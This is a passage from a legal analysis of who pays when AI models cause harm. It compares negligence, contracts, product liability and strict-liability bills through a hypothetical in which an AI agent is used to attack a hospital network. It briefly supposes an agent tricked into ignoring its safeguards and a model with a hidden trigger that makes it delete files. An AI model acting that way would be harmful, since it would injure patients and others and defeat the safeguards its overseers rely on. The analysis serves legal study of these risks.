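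Negligence also gives the developer an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive is significant, but on his own figures it is too small. The programme costs $200 million, while a developer that ignored the courts and chose the basic programme would expect to lose only $60 million. Negligence improves on strict liability here, but it does not solve the problem of a judgment-proof developer.

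His last main argument is that victims struggle to prove an attacker used a particular model if its developer published the weights, because the developer then has no record of who uses it. This gives developers a reason to publish weights, even though that is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law a court can find that choice itself negligent, whereas under strict liability the choice does not affect whether they are liable.

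Ramakrishnan supports negligence, but he wants courts to extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Shutting down a hospital's computers is a crime, so the extended duty might cover the hospital network's lost income. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, without further evidence about the developer's conduct. He is open to strict product liability for malfunctions this obvious.

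He is less definite about misuse. He calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for it, but doesn't settle how far their liability should go. He accepts that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early to protect useful services.

He also concedes that the threat of lawsuits, under negligence or strict liability, discourages developers from looking for dangers. An internal report that the model can attack hospitals might prevent an attack, but it would also be the hospital network's best evidence in court if one happened. He therefore thinks that liability after the fact is inadequate by itself and that governments urgently need to regulate frontier models before harm occurs.

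### The missing standard of care

Critics object that "reasonable care" means very little for a technology this new. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, points out that the United States has no single federal standard for harmful uses of AI, so courts have to work out the standard case by case. Weil goes further and argues that some dangerous behaviour emerges from a model in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent, so there may be no reasonable precaution that a court could fault the developer for omitting.

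Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use, even if better labelling or manufacturing would not have made it safe. He doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who knew that a model might behave dangerously and that nobody could prevent this, but released it anyway. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

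A court does not need an official standard to decide whether a developer was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that American courts ask what is reasonable, which may be more than what is common in the industry. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. The court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may therefore already carry legal weight. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that complying with good standards would be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not automatic proof.

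These replies show that a court could find a developer negligent, but the developer can't learn from them beforehand what it has to do. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and two juries could decide differently about the same model. This uncertainty is tolerable if the goal is only to give victims a fair chance in court, but it is a serious defect if liability must be assigned before release.

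### What the contracts settle

Contracts are more predictable than negligence law. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* predicts that they will be the most important legal framework for accidental harm in most commercial settings, with negligence as a fallback between the companies involved.

Developers' standard business terms have commonly limited a developer's liability to a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a clause, the deployer in the hospital case could recover at most $200,000 from the developer, or 0.05% of the $400 million loss.

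Developers also often give an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's loss, for intellectual property claims. If a novelist sues the deployer because the model reproduced a chapter of her book, the developer may have to pay. The indemnity doesn't cover claims over an attack on a hospital. Shoosmiths notes that AI vendors offer basic indemnities of this kind but are reluctant to cover losses from how customers use their models. The difference makes some commercial sense, since a developer chooses its training data but has much less control over its customers' products.

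Small companies, such as the deployer in the hospital case, have little power to change these terms. Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says that providers of frontier models often disclaim liability for the accuracy of their output, and that suppliers who build on those models may pass the same limits on to their own customers. A&O Shearman describes deployers as the "squeezed middle". *Risky Business* (December 2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined how risk passes to small firms. Whittaker cites it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* on how such negotiations work in practice.

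### The hospital network's three claims

The network's claim against the stranger is the easiest to prove, because the attack was deliberate, but the stranger almost certainly can't pay.

The network would look for specific lapses by the deployer, such as letting anonymous users run the agent, giving it tools that no customer needed, or ignoring complaints about the account. The network must then show that fixing the lapse would have stopped the attack, and that the stranger's crime did not break the chain of causation. If it succeeds, it can collect about $5 million.

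The claim against the developer is worth far more and is harder to win. The network must prove that this model made the attack possible, which is feasible if the developer's servers kept records. It must identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, such as testing the model for this kind of attack or blocking the account, and show that the precaution would have prevented or reduced the harm. It must also persuade the court that a developer owes a duty to the victims of a stranger's attack, and that the duty covers lost income as well as injuries.

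The $200,000 cap would not affect this claim, because a contract limits only the rights of the parties who agree to it, and the hospital network was not a party. If the network won the full $400 million and collected $5 million from the deployer, the developer would owe the other $395 million. Its insurance would cover $300 million, and it would have to pay the remaining $95 million itself. The cap matters only when the deployer asks the developer to reimburse it. The contract might also require the deployer to reimburse the developer, but the deployer would have no money left after paying the $5 million.

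A court could reduce the award if the hospital network had ignored known flaws in its own software. A finding that the network was 25% to blame would cut $400 million to $300 million. Some American states also make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury in such a state put 80% of the blame on the stranger and 10% on each company, the developer would owe $40 million. The patients might also sue the hospital network for failing to protect the systems their care depended on.

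### Whether an answer after trial is soon enough

Negligence law makes whoever was careless pay, but courts have not decided enough cases about foundation models for lawyers and insurers to reliably predict who that will be. A supporter of negligence could say that this rule already assigns liability, roughly as it does for car accidents in many countries, where few people complain that nobody knows who is liable until after the crash. But courts have dealt with so many crashes that lawyers and insurers can usually predict the result. Early lawsuits over foundation models may not create a similar record. A Florida case over a teenager's suicide, the first major US suit about a chatbot built on a foundation model, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, but in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it along with four related cases. The settlements may compensate the families, but they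 don't establish who would be liable in later cases.

Until a court finds fault, the victim bears the loss. According to Freshfields, the UK taskforce's phrase for this is "the risk of harm lies where it falls". In the hospital case, a regulator reading the law and the contracts on the day of release could be sure only that the deployer would recover no more than $200,000 from the developer. The regulator could not tell whether the developer would owe the hospital network nothing, $40 million or $395 million.

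Liability this uncertain should not count as assigned. A rule requiring assignment before release would need to name someone to pay the victim first, whatever a court later decides about fault. The companies could then use negligence law and their contracts to argue over who reimburses whom, while the hospital network continued treating patients.

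## Deciding whether a model is a defective product

Product liability comes closer to settling in advance who will pay, because people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. But people harmed by an AI model can rely on this rule only if the law treats the model as a product, and they must still show that it was defective.

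### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A kettle has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, for instance because it left the factory with a cracked rivet in its handle. It has a *design defect* if the design itself is unsafe, for instance because it gives every kettle of that type a weak handle. It has a *warning defect* if the maker failed to warn buyers about a risk, such as the handle getting hot on a gas stove.

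Manufacturing defects are usually the easiest to prove, because the victim can compare the faulty product with a sound one. Models seem to have no such defects, because every customer uses the same parameters. However, some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. If the rules forbid help with cyberattacks and the model helps anyway, a victim could argue that it departed from its intended design. The developer would reply that training can only make a model likely to follow the rules, so an occasional lapse is part of the design. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

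A warning would have done little in the hospital case, because the stranger would have ignored it and the hospital network would never have seen it. The main dispute would be about the model's design, and American courts use two tests for design defects.

Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a kettle that explodes, but less well for new technology, because consumers may not know what to expect. Most people would expect a chatbot not to coach a child through suicide, but few know how hard it should be to make an AI office agent attack a hospital.

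Under the *risk-utility test*, a court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. In many states the victim must identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a change that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Roughly, the design is defective if

cost of the change < harm that the change would be expected to prevent,

where the cost includes any usefulness that the product would lose. If two extra rivets cost 10 cents per kettle and prevent an average of 50 cents' worth of burns, a kettle without them is defective. California lets victims use either test. Under its version of the risk-utility test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

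### An alternative design for a model that sometimes refuses

An engineer can test an alternative design for a kettle by adding two rivets. For a model, an alternative design might mean different training, a separate filter that blocks some requests, or an identity check for certain users. The filter and the identity check are fairly easy to assess, but different training is harder because teaching a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it answers others, and nobody knows exactly how until the model has been trained.

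The result also depends on whether the court judges one reply or the developer's policy for all replies. Comparing policies makes more sense, because the developer could not have refused only the stranger. Security staff at a hospital might type nearly the same request to test their own network. Refusing the stranger's request alone would have cost nothing and saved $400 million, and if courts judged single replies, almost every harmful one would be defective for the same reason.

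Suppose criminals who use the model to attack networks cause an average of $20 million of harm a year, and the developer could have made either of these changes:

| Change | Yearly cost, including lost usefulness | Yearly harm prevented | Reasonable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request about network flaws | $50 million | $18 million | No |
| Check the identity of users who ask for attack tools | $4 million | $12 million | Yes |

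On these invented figures, a model is defective only if it lacks identity checks. Criminals would still cause $8 million of harm a year using a model with those checks, and their victims would get nothing, even though lawyers call this liability "strict". Many American scholars accept that the risk-utility test is close to negligence. A court must also estimate how much harm each change would prevent, and for a new model that estimate may be little better than a guess.

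### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They have also been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products. If a guidebook misidentifies a poisonous mushroom and a reader eats it, the reader usually can't bring a product liability claim against the publisher.

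*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, raised both problems. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her son Sewell died. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had alleged, for example, that the app didn't confirm users' ages and that its designers had programmed its characters to use human mannerisms. The judge drew on an earlier Florida case in which Lyft's app was ruled a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone.

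Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

The ruling on Google may matter most to developers. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original version of the underlying model and helped integrate its technology into the app. The judge decided that, if this was true, Google could be liable as a component manufacturer. The developer in the hospital case also supplied the model inside someone else's product. But if it only sold the deployer access on standard terms, it played a smaller part than Google allegedly did, and the hospital network would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

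The ruling has limited force. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. Because the defendants later agreed to settle, no jury or appeal court will review it.

A state court in San Francisco is now considering whether ChatGPT is a defective product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him explicit information about methods. They argue that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The court coordinated *Raine* with eleven other suits in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family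 Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, an issue that remains central to the litigation.

Other developments in 2026 have also left open whether a model is a product. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let a case about a murder and suicide go ahead, but the dispute was over whether the case should wait for related state proceedings. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* notes that a jury has applied product liability reasoning to the design of an algorithm, which may encourage similar claims about AI. It also describes an insurance company's suit accusing ChatGPT of practising law without a licence. The insurer treats OpenAI as providing a professional service, so plaintiffs don't always want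 AI to be treated as a product.

Developers seem to be losing an important defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots.

Most of these cases concern people who talked to a chatbot and then harmed themselves. The hospital network never used the agent, so its position is more like that of a plaintiff who is suing over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

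The hospital network has one advantage over these plaintiffs because the agent sent commands that shut down computers, and such commands are much less like a published book than a conversation is. State attorneys general have begun to raise this kind of harm too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits they filed in October, which mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety but also cite the danger of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes.

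### A bill that would make frontier models products

A state legislature could settle whether a frontier model is a product or a service by passing the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The bill would treat every frontier model as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and its developer as the manufacturer. It defines a frontier model partly by what the model could do without meaningful human control, such as cause deaths or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. After an accident, a developer might therefore dispute whether the law covered its model.

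Harmful outputs would count as part of the product even if no one had foreseen them. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

The developer would remain the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not be enough, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. Developers know that users remove safeguards from open-weight models, so the publisher of such a model would usually remain liable if this happened.

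If several companies helped cause the harm, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. The bill would also void contracts that require a deployer to cover the developer's liability. In the hospital case, the developer would have to pay whatever the deployer could not.

The victim would still have to prove a defect. Courts would use the existing tests, along with a long list of factors, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, and whether sufficiently independent testers had examined it. A developer would have to keep records on these points for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against the developer.

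This list is far more useful to a developer than being told to take "reasonable care". But most of the factors concern the developer's precautions, so a trial under the bill could look much like a negligence trial. The bill doesn't require anyone to carry insurance, so it wouldn't ensure that there is money to pay damages. It would also apply to harm from models released before it became law, so it would assign liability for those models only after their release.

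### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. EU countries have until that date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, so those rules would cover a model released in November 2026 unless a later update changed it substantially.

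The directive defines a product as any movable item, including electricity, raw materials and software. Its preamble mentions AI systems and covers software that customers use through the cloud. Like American law, it excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so bad medical advice from a chatbot might fall outside it, but an agent that shuts down computers should be covered.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, taking into account the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable uses and any ability to learn after release. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

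In the hospital case, the deployer would be the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer would be the manufacturer of a component. If both were liable, a victim could collect the full amount from either. If the developer was based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative there could be liable as well. Contracts can't limit what any of them owes the victim, and national law can't cap it.

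Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes.

The directive also covers financial losses that follow from these harms, such as the lost wages of someone too badly injured to work, but not purely financial loss.

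Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

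A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and victims don't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Someone who *substantially modifies* a product and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. If the deployer had fine-tuned the model to find security flaws, the outcome might depend on whether the developer had mentioned that use in its risk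 assessment. This gives developers an incentive to write narrow risk assessments, because modifications they leave out are more likely to become someone else's responsibility.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. For example, if a university publishes a model for free and a company builds it into a product, the company is liable for defects in the model and the university is not. The exemption may not cover a large company that gives away an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services, because the directive can treat free supply as commercial. If the exemption applied in the hospital case, the injured patients could claim only against the deployer's $5 million.

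### Risks that nobody could have discovered

Under the directive's *development risk defence*, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. If the developer of a general-purpose model can use this defence whenever a danger unknown at release appears, the victims bear the loss.

An undiscoverable defect is different from an unforeseen use. Suppose a kettle's handle contains a new alloy that turns brittle after five years, and no laboratory could have detected this when the kettle went on sale. The defect was undiscoverable, so the defence applies. If someone instead uses the kettle to melt candle wax and starts a fire, the use may have been unforeseen, but the kettle may not be defective, in which case the manufacturer doesn't need the defence.

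A model can cause harm through a defect that no one could have discovered, or without being defective. Its training might leave it with a hidden tendency to delete files when it encounters a rare phrase, which no existing test could reveal. Or a burglar might work out when a street's residents are away by using a scheduling assistant that has no defects. Neither group of victims would be compensated. The developer could avoid liability for the deleted files by proving that the defect was undiscoverable, while the burgled residents would have to prove that the assistant was defective. Abolishing the defence for undiscoverable defects would therefore help only the people who lost files.

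The test for the defence is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. If the manufacturer still controls the product, later knowledge apparently counts too. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could therefore lose the defence once researchers publish a way to find the defect. The preamble also says that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, but it doesn't explain how this fits with the defence.

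Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on what it means to "discover" a defect in a model. A victim could argue that anyone can discover any behaviour by typing the right request, in which case the defence would rarely succeed. The developer would reply that there are too many possible requests to try them all, and that nobody had reason to try the one that caused the harm.

An English case under the 1985 directive supports the victim. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first they had no test that could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows users can prompt models to bypass their safeguards could not use the defence merely because it had never seen the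 stranger's particular trick. The developer could still use the defence if the danger were of a new kind.

EU countries can remove the defence for specific categories of product if they can justify this on public-interest grounds, so a country that wanted developers to pay for unknown defects could exclude general-purpose models. It would have to notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all.

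Most American states reach a similar result without a separate defence, because victims usually have to show that a design's risks were foreseeable when the company sold the product. The Future of Life Institute's bill would weaken this protection. Courts would still consider the state of the art at the time, but a developer could not rely on the state of the art if its controls, safeguards or testing fell short of the practices in the bill. A developer that followed those practices might owe nothing for harm from an unknown danger. The institute has also drafted a strict liability bill.

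### The hospital attack under both systems

Suppose the $400 million loss breaks down as follows, and that a US court has accepted that both the agent and the model are products:

| Loss | Amount | US product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to eight patients | $16 million | Covered | Covered |
| Ruined hospital equipment | $24 million | Usually covered | Not covered |
| Corrupted hospital records | $20 million | Unclear | Not covered |
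| Lost income and other costs | $340 million | Usually not covered, unless it follows from physical damage | Not covered |

In the United States, the patients and the hospital network would probably argue that the model should have had identity checks. The developer would answer, as it would in a negligence case, that the stranger's crime was unforeseeable. If the victims won $40 million for the injuries and equipment, the deployer could pay $5 million and the developer's insurer would pay the other $35 million. The developer could owe far more if the network showed that it lost income because the attack destroyed its equipment.

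In the EU, the patients could claim $16 million between them, or 4% of the total loss, but they would first have to show that the agent or the model was defective. The preamble counts some misuse as reasonably foreseeable, but its examples are children and workers who lose concentration, which are very different from a criminal attack. But once victims have proved a defect, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The preamble's example is someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

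If the stranger had tricked the agent into ignoring its safeguards, the patients could describe the trick as exploiting a vulnerability. If the agent had no safeguards and followed the stranger's instructions, the developer might argue that there was no vulnerability. A court that accepted this argument would reward the developer for leaving the safeguards out. It could avoid that result by holding that the public is entitled to expect safeguards in any agent capable of attacking a hospital.

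The developer could also blame the deployer. A component manufacturer owes nothing if it proves the design of the finished product caused the defect, for instance because the deployer let anonymous users run powerful tools. If this argument succeeded, the patients would share the deployer's $5 million and remain $11 million short. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but doesn't require them to.

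The hospital network is not a natural person, so it would have to seek its $384 million under national law, usually by proving fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to make such claims easier for victims of AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

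In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued that product liability remains a poor way to compensate victims of AI, partly because they must still prove a defect. He recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems instead. Under that rule, the patients would have to show only that the agent had harmed them, not that anything was wrong with it.

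## Making developers strictly liable for harms nobody foresaw

Strict liability of the kind Bertolini recommends suits general-purpose models because, like the rule for people who keep tigers, it establishes who pays without listing the possible harms. If someone uses a model in a way no engineer had imagined and a person gets hurt, the developer pays for the harm.

Strict liability differs most from negligence when the developer has been careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that AI agents pose to third parties. Strict liability moves the cost of the remaining danger from the victims to the developer. This gives the developer a reason to run more tests than a court would demand, or to hold back a model that testing cannot make safe.

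*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes a common argument for special AI rules, that AI is too unpredictable for courts to trace the harm it causes back to anything a person did. But even if courts can trace the harm, a careful developer owes the victims nothing under negligence law.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts have applied strict liability to a few activities since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. American courts call such activities *abnormally dangerous*, and the usual example is blasting with dynamite.

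The second edition of the Restatement of Torts lists six factors, which a court weighs together:

| Factor | Blasting in a town | Releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Yes, across millions of users, though most uses are harmless |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes | Usually not, but the worst cases could be far worse than any blast |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Yes | Probably, since nobody can test every request |
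| The activity is uncommon | Yes | Disputed |
| The place is unsuitable | Yes | Hardly applies, because a model has no fixed site |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Sometimes | Disputed |

Developers could contest the third factor by citing *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990). A railway tank car had leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. If identity checks would have stopped the hospital attack, the developer could likewise argue that ordinary care could have prevented it. The victims would answer that such checks stop only misuse that somebody has thought of.

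The fourth factor, common usage, depends on whether the court looks at training a model or using one. Driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, but courts don't call it abnormally dangerous because nearly everyone does it. Using a frontier model is about as ordinary as driving, but hardly anyone trains one. The third edition of the Restatement helps developers, since it treats running power lines as common usage because the lines reach almost every home, even though only utilities run them.

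To apply the last factor, a court would have to weigh the value of everything people do with a model against a danger that nobody can measure. The third edition drops this comparison and requires only that the activity be uncommon and create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Strict liability doesn't cover every unforeseen harm. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their kittens. Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because frightening mink is not one of the risks that make blasting dangerous. If a court decided that frontier models are dangerous because of the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, victims of an entirely new kind of harm would also be unable to rely on strict liability.

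Developers also object to paying for other people's crimes. Alaska's supreme court rejected a similar objection in *Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund* (1978), after thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their burglary and damaged buildings up to two miles away. It held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable, partly because such a crime was not extraordinary. But courts have generally refused to extend this strict liability to companies that sell handguns, reasoning that the danger comes from firing a gun, not from selling it.

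A model on the developer's own servers is more like the explosives, because it stays under the developer's control, while a published open-weight model is more like the gun. A court that followed these cases closely might therefore be more lenient towards open-weight releases, even though the developer can't undo them.

### The ARCH Act

A legislature can avoid most of these arguments by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states known as the ARCH Act, would do this for the development, training and release of frontier models. A developer would be liable for all "catastrophic harm" that its model caused, whatever precautions it had taken. The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

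- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of an asset whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economy, public health or safety
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The bill avoids the mink farmer's problem because it defines harm by its size. A catastrophe of a kind nobody had imagined would count if it was big enough.

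These thresholds also partly weaken Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability would make models refuse useful questions. If one person misuses a model's answer about medicine doses and dies, the developer owes nothing under the Act. But the Act adds up deaths and injuries across all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so 100 separate overdoses in that period could meet the threshold. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might therefore still prefer its models to refuse such questions.

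The thresholds also create odd results. If 99 people died, their families would have no claim under the Act, but a hundredth death within the same 12 months would give every family a claim. The families of the first people to die might not know for months whether they needed to prove negligence.

The bill counts a company as a developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The figure is in brackets, so each state could choose its own. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the case for the bill, applies the threshold to the model, but the bill's text applies it to the developer. A company that had once trained a model above the threshold would therefore also be liable for a small model that could cause a catastrophe, while a company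 that had never passed the threshold would not be liable under the Act for an equally dangerous one.

Several frontier developers may have worked on the same model, for instance if one trained it and another fine-tuned it. Victims could collect full damages from either. If the harm came to $2 billion and a court held the first developer responsible for 70% of it, that developer could pay the full amount and then recover $600 million from the second. Victims would not have to argue over which developer's training caused which part of the harm, and if one developer went bankrupt, the other would have to cover its share.

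The Act makes the developer liable and exempts everyone else, including deployers, distributors, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, unless they are under common control with the developer. The exemption covers a small firm that fine-tunes the model, even if the firm removes the model's safeguards, as long as it isn't a frontier developer itself.

One objection is that strict developer liability ignores the choices of the people who use the model. A criminal who orders an attack is more to blame than the company whose model carried it out, and a deployer with no liability may be careless about its customers. The bill partly addresses this by leaving other laws in place, so prosecutors could still charge the criminal and victims could still sue a careless deployer for negligence. Under the bill, the developer pays because it usually has more money and more control over the model's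 abilities, not because it is the most to blame.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises a different concern, that strict liability might push AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for any harm a customer's product causes with its model may well prefer to sell the product itself, because it would then control the safeguards and keep all the revenue.

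Like the institute's product liability bill, the Act would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability. Read literally, the clause would also void liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer and a liability policy is a promise to cover the policyholder's liability. A court would probably avoid such a strange result, but an insurer might not want to rely on that. A legislature could remove the doubt with one sentence.

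As in the product liability bill, the model's autonomy is no defence. California already has a version of this rule. According to the law firm Jones Walker, AB 316, signed in October 2025, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. However, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the statute does not create strict liability.

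### No money and no gate

The ARCH Act assigns liability more clearly than negligence or product liability does, but it doesn't require developers to insure themselves, hold any assets or join a pool. It also sets no conditions for releasing a model, so a developer with no money could still release one.

The institute's own argument makes this a serious omission. In its summary of the bill, the institute writes that a single failure could be more than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A developer probably couldn't absorb it either. The institute hopes the threat of liability will make developers improve their models before release. But that threat is weaker for a judgment-proof developer, as Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion disaster showed.

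The state would compete with victims for the same money. Its attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't put victims ahead of the state if the developer can't pay both.

### Five years for open-weight models

Unknown uses become a problem again when a developer publishes a model's weights. For such releases, a separate clause of the ARCH Act makes the developer strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or from any model derived from it, within five years.

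Suppose two developers release equally capable models, one through its own servers and the other as open weights. Two years later, criminals use each model to cause a disaster that nobody foresaw. The developer that kept its model on its servers would be liable, while the open-weight developer could argue that it was not. If criminals instead used the open-weight model for an ordinary cyberattack in the sixth year after release, its developer could argue that its liability had expired, even though the model would be no less dangerous.

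Victims could respond by citing another clause, which makes developers liable for "all" catastrophic harm from their models and doesn't mention foreseeability or time. They could argue that the open-weight clause only adds liability for models that other people derive from the original. The bill doesn't specify which clause prevails. The institute's summary supports the developer's reading, because it mentions foreseeability and the five years but doesn't suggest that any wider liability applies to open-weight releases.

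A company might never publish a model's weights if it could face claims for decades, and Kahn reports that strict liability could curtail open-source AI development. These are reasons to limit liability, but limiting it to foreseeable harms rewards developers for publishing weights just when nobody knows what the model might do.

LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests considering almost the opposite rule, under which developers would be strictly liable for malicious use of open-weight or stolen models. It argues that people with access to the weights can remove safeguards more easily, and that the company can't regain control of the model afterwards. Congress has already imposed strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment, and someone who buries leaking drums remains liable for the pollution long after losing control of it.

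### The hospital attack under the ARCH Act

The attack on the hospital network is too small for three of the Act's four thresholds. It injured eight people, killed nobody, and caused $44 million in damage to equipment and records. The victims would have to meet the fourth threshold, which requires showing that the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure but sets no minimum dollar loss.

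The bill uses the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy or public health. One hospital network might not meet that standard, but the bill's alternative, a debilitating impact on the state, is easier to meet. Victims would probably qualify if the network ran most of the emergency rooms in Vermont, but might not if it ran three of the many hospitals in Los Angeles, even if their losses were identical.

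If they did qualify, the developer would probably argue that the stranger's crime was the real cause. The bill has no provision on users' crimes, so a court might still have to choose between the explosives case and the handgun cases.

The court would also have to decide which losses to compensate. The bill doesn't specify whether "all catastrophic harm" includes lost income. If it does, the developer would owe $400 million, of which its insurer would pay $300 million. If the court compensated only injuries and damage to property and records, the developer would owe $60 million, and its insurer would pay all of it. If the disruption wasn't serious enough, the developer would owe nothing under the Act, and the victims would have to prove negligence or a defect.

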